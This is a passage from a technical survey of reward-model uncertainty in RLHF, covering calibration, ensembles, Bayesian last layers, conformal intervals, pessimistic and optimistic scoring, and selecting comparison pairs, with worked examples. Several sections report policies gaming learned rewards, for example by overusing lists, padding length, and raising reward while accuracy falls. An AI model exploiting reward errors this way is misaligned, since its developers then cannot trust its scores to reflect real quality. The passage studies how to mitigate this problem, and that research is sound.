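In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong. The reward model gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were correct. One likely reason is that calibration depends on how common correct answers are. About 36% of the answers in the calibration data were correct. If a given score is equally strong evidence of correctness in both sets, a score that corresponds to a 50% chance of being correct in the calibration data corresponds to only a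 27% chance on the hard problems. A new policy can change the proportion of correct answers without writing any unfamiliar kinds of answer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They didn't try this during training, but in a separate test on programming problems, a hundred new labels cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. They used one training run per reward and judged answers on correctness, which doesn't depend on a rater's taste. They never trained the reward model on the policy's answers, so their results show how a change of policy affects calibration, but not how repeated retraining does.

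### What disagreement between reward models measures

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and measure how much their scores for an answer differ. This comparison can mislead because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, they make the same prediction, yet their scores for the first answer have a standard deviation of about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore adds a training-loss term that keeps scores centred on zero.

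A more serious problem is that the models may share an error. Suppose each of K models has an error with variance σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

error variance of the average score = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

expected variance between the models = σ² (1 − ρ)

If five reward models each have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average score is typically off by 0.92σ, while the standard deviation of their scores is only about 0.45σ. Adding more models hardly helps, because the average's typical error can't fall below 0.89σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an average of reward models is close enough to the gold reward on the starting policy's answers, the gains from training against it carry over to the gold reward, but shared errors limit how close the average can get.

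Reward models that differ only in their random seeds learn from the same comparisons, so they share the same label noise and the same missing pairs. Fitting each model to a random resample of the comparisons would reveal some of the effect of label noise. It would not reproduce the effect of adaptive collection, because different labels in the first round would have led to a different policy and different pairs in the second round.

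The models also share any misspecification. If several reward models that use only length were trained on 10,000 comparisons between answers with no paragraphs and answers with one, their slopes would be within a few hundredths of one another. Their scores for two-paragraph answers would then be almost identical, but all wrong.

### How ensembles did in practice

The first study to use ensembles against overoptimisation in language models had encouraging results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to evaluate the results. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

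When a policy chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered performance.

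Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point at the largest size. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen answers was best.

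Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more and overrated the answers the others scored highest, so ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model trained on the same data judged that answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Anthropic's test, which were fitted to separate halves of the comparisons, had the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the problem.

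Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member gave high scores to the same fault. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

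Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee enough variety either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on school maths problems, and its reward was the average confidence of four evaluators in each solution. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the other three were frozen models from three other organisations. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment didn't test whether a more cautious rule than averaging would have helped.

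### Uncertainty from the last layer

Ensembles take a lot of compute because every model must score each answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argued for estimates that a developer could add to an existing reward model. Such estimates usually treat everything except the last layer as fixed, which makes the reward model the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe.

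A Bayesian version starts with a normal prior on the last layer's coefficients, centred on zero with variance 1/λ. It finds the most probable coefficients given the comparisons, then approximates the posterior by a normal distribution whose width depends on how sharply the probability falls away from that peak. This is the Laplace approximation. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the feature lists of the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison, and p the predicted chance of the rater's choice. The sharpness of the peak is the matrix

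H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all comparisons. If two answers' features differ by δ, their score difference has a standard deviation of √(δᵀH⁻¹δ).

LinUCB and similar bandit algorithms use elliptical bounds, which come from almost the same formula but without the factor p(1 − p). The plausible coefficients form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions where the compared answers differed often and wide elsewhere. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor even in its Bayesian method, because the factor changes with every refit and the whole sum would need recalculating.

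Suppose the two features are length and the use of bullet points, λ is 1, and 100 comparisons involve answers that differ by one unit in length but not in bullets. If the pairs are evenly matched, the standard deviation for a unit of length is 1/√26, or about 0.20, while the one for bullets stays at its initial value of 1. If the longer answer instead wins 99 of the 100 comparisons, they carry much less information, and the standard deviation for length is about 0.45. The elliptical formula gives 0.10 for length in both cases. Doubling it would be about right for the even pairs but would understate the uncertainty for the lopsided ones.

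Neither formula includes the probability of collecting a comparison. This omission is harmless for the Bayesian version if the scores are linear in fixed features and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the sampling rule then drops out of the likelihood. Under similar assumptions, a multiplier from bandit theory keeps elliptical bounds valid when collection is adaptive. But developers often train the whole network on the same comparisons, so the features also depend on the data, and the formulas leave out the resulting error. They also can't measure uncertainty about a feature the model lacks, so the length-only reward model would have a narrow bound for two paragraphs.

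*RewardUQ* trained ensembles and Bayesian last layers on public preference data and tested them on another benchmark. Expected calibration errors were below 0.1, and no method was consistently best. Starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method. The bounds had errors below 0.01, but that measure counts only cases where the observed share of choices in a group falls outside the group's average bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly. Partly for this reason, the ranking of methods also rewards correct predictions with narrow bounds and penalises wrong ones.

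Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used conformal prediction instead. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating. On a separate calibration set, they measure how wide a band of quantiles must be to contain the actual rating 90% of the time, then use that width for new answers. The 90% guarantee requires the calibration answers and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails once the policy starts writing answers that differ from those in the calibration set. Their comparison of methods on fixed datasets found that narrow intervals went with accurate predictions, but it doesn't report how often the intervals contain the true rating.

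None of these studies measures the coverage of a neural reward model's intervals over several rounds of retraining, and perhaps no published study does. The repeated gold-model experiment suggested earlier for isolating bias could also measure coverage if the experimenter counted, after each round, how often each pair's interval contained the gold difference.

### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimism means giving an answer a lower score when the reward model is unsure about it, so that the policy gains less from exploiting errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules Coste and colleagues tested are versions of one formula. It imagines an opponent who can make low scores more probable but pays for departing from the reward model's own distribution of scores. The resulting score is

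−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E averages over the possible scores r, and β sets the price the opponent pays. As β grows, the result approaches the average score, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest. For a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the penalty on the policy, which removes a setting to tune, though they note that the two need not be equal.

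Suppose five reward models give an answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3.

| Rule | β = 5 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lowest score | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Full pessimistic formula | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.5 | −4.0 |

When β is small, the variance rule can give a score lower than any of the five models gave. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical relative error at about 71%, and dividing by a small β magnifies that error.

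Pessimism lowers scores further than the shrinkage that corrects the optimizer's curse. In an earlier example, shrinkage lowered two answers' scores from 2.0 and 1.6 to 1.0 and 1.28, and the first fell more because it was noisier. The remaining variances are 0.5 and 0.2, so with β at 0.5, the pessimistic scores are 0.50 and 1.08. If the prior is right, the shrunk scores are already right on average, so the pessimistic ones are too low on average. A developer accepts this bias to avoid a serious mistake.

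Pessimism makes a policy even less likely to return to an answer it abandoned because of an unluckily low score. The next table uses the same assumptions as before and the same answers A, B and C, whose true qualities are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.2 and whose first scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 2.4. It compares choosing by the average score alone with choosing after subtracting or adding 2/√n, where n is the answer's number of labels, including the first score.

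| Rule | Answers written in the first six rounds |
|---|---|
| Average score | A, C, A, C, A, C |
| Average minus 2/√n | A, A, A, A, A, A |
| Average plus 2/√n | A, C, A, C, B, B |

The pessimistic rule keeps choosing A, the worst answer, because each new label lowers A's average but also reduces its uncertainty penalty, so A's adjusted score never falls below C's. The optimistic rule reaches B, the best answer, in the fifth round. Pessimism is easier to defend when the developer can't collect more labels, because then no new label can show whether B was underrated.

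Pan and colleagues propose a milder use of uncertainty, which reduces an answer's influence on training without lowering its score. They use GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for its group. In their example, the group average is 9, so training encourages a padded answer that scores 20 and discourages a good one that scores 8. Their method gives the padded answer a weight close to zero if the uncertainty interval around its score is wide. But that score still counts towards the group average, so the good answer remains below average.

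### Raising uncertain scores

Optimism is the standard remedy for neglected options in bandit problems, and the bonus in UCB algorithms is an example. For large networks, the difficulty is working out how large the bonus should be. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem by biasing the fitted reward on purpose. They choose the reward function r that minimises

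loss(r) − α J*(r)

where the loss is the usual one for comparisons and α sets the strength of the optimism. J*(r) is the average score that the best possible policy would achieve if r were correct, less the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, this favours one under which some policy could do very well. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a pessimistic version for developers who can't collect new data.

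Adding 10 to every score would raise J* by 10 and leave the loss unchanged, so the method needs a fixed zero point. Mei and colleagues require the average score to be zero under a chosen reference distribution, the calibration policy. With that condition, they show that

J*(r) = −β × average of log[π_r(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where π_r is the best policy for r, π₀ is the starting policy, and the average is over the calibration policy's answers. Raising J* therefore means making those answers less likely, and the developer never has to calculate an uncertainty.

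Suppose the starting policy writes a certain answer 1% of the time, and that answer has won one of its four comparisons. All the other answers are equally good and well measured. Ordinary fitting scores the rare answer 1.10 below the others. If the starting policy is also the calibration policy, β is 0.05 and α is 2.5, the optimistic objective is lowest when the rare answer scores 1.89 above the others, and the next policy would write it almost every time. If the answer had instead won 10 of 40 comparisons, a score that high would fit the data too badly, and the fitted score would stay about 1.10 below the others. The method leads the policy to try answers with little data again, as intended, but its scores are no longer estimates of quality. A developer who also wants to measure progress should fit a second reward model without the bias.

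Trying the neglected answer isn't enough if it is compared only with itself. The algorithm of Mei and colleagues draws both answers in a pair from the new policy, so in this example nearly every pair would contain the same answer twice. Pairing the new policy's answers with an older policy's would be more informative. The theory reflects a similar difficulty. If scores are linear in known features, the bound on total reward lost over T rounds grows roughly with √T, but it also includes a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the coefficients. With C at 1 and β at 0.05, that factor is about 3.6 billion.

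In simulated bandit problems with 10 and 50 possible answers, a suitable α led to slightly more lost reward than ordinary fitting in the first hundred rounds, but less in the long run. Optimism is harder to use with language models, because a policy can write an enormous number of strange answers that no rater has seen. An optimistic rule may favour any of them, and most are bad. New labels can correct the overestimates, but only after raters have read the bad answers. Optimism based on disagreement can also miss underrated answers, because an answer that all the reward models underrate by the same amount gets no bonus.

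### Choosing which pairs to label

Uncertainty can also guide the choice of comparisons without changing any scores. With elliptical bounds, if a pair's score difference has a squared uncertainty of u², one comparison of that pair reduces it to

u² / (1 + u²)

In the example with length and bullets, comparing two answers that differ only in bullets lowers the squared uncertainty about bullets from 1 to 0.5. Another comparison of answers that differ only in length lowers the squared uncertainty about length from 1/101 to 1/102. The rule therefore selects a list and a plain answer for the rater to compare. This comparison was missing from the earlier example about lists.

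Some methods instead select pairs with similar scores, where the predicted probability that either response is preferred is close to 50%. This can waste labels on equally good responses, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The disagreement rule of Asghari and colleagues avoids this waste.

Selecting uncertain pairs can correct inflated scores among the highest-scoring answers if the networks' scores for those answers differ. It helps less with answers the policy now rarely produces, because the candidates usually come from the current policy. An answer produced once in a thousand attempts appears in only about 1.6% of sets of sixteen, however uncertain its score is. Adding candidates from earlier policies would make such answers more likely to appear. Some pairs should also be chosen at random, because the networks can all give an answer similar wrong scores. Random selection also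 keeps each candidate pair's probability of being collected above zero, so that the data can be weighted later.
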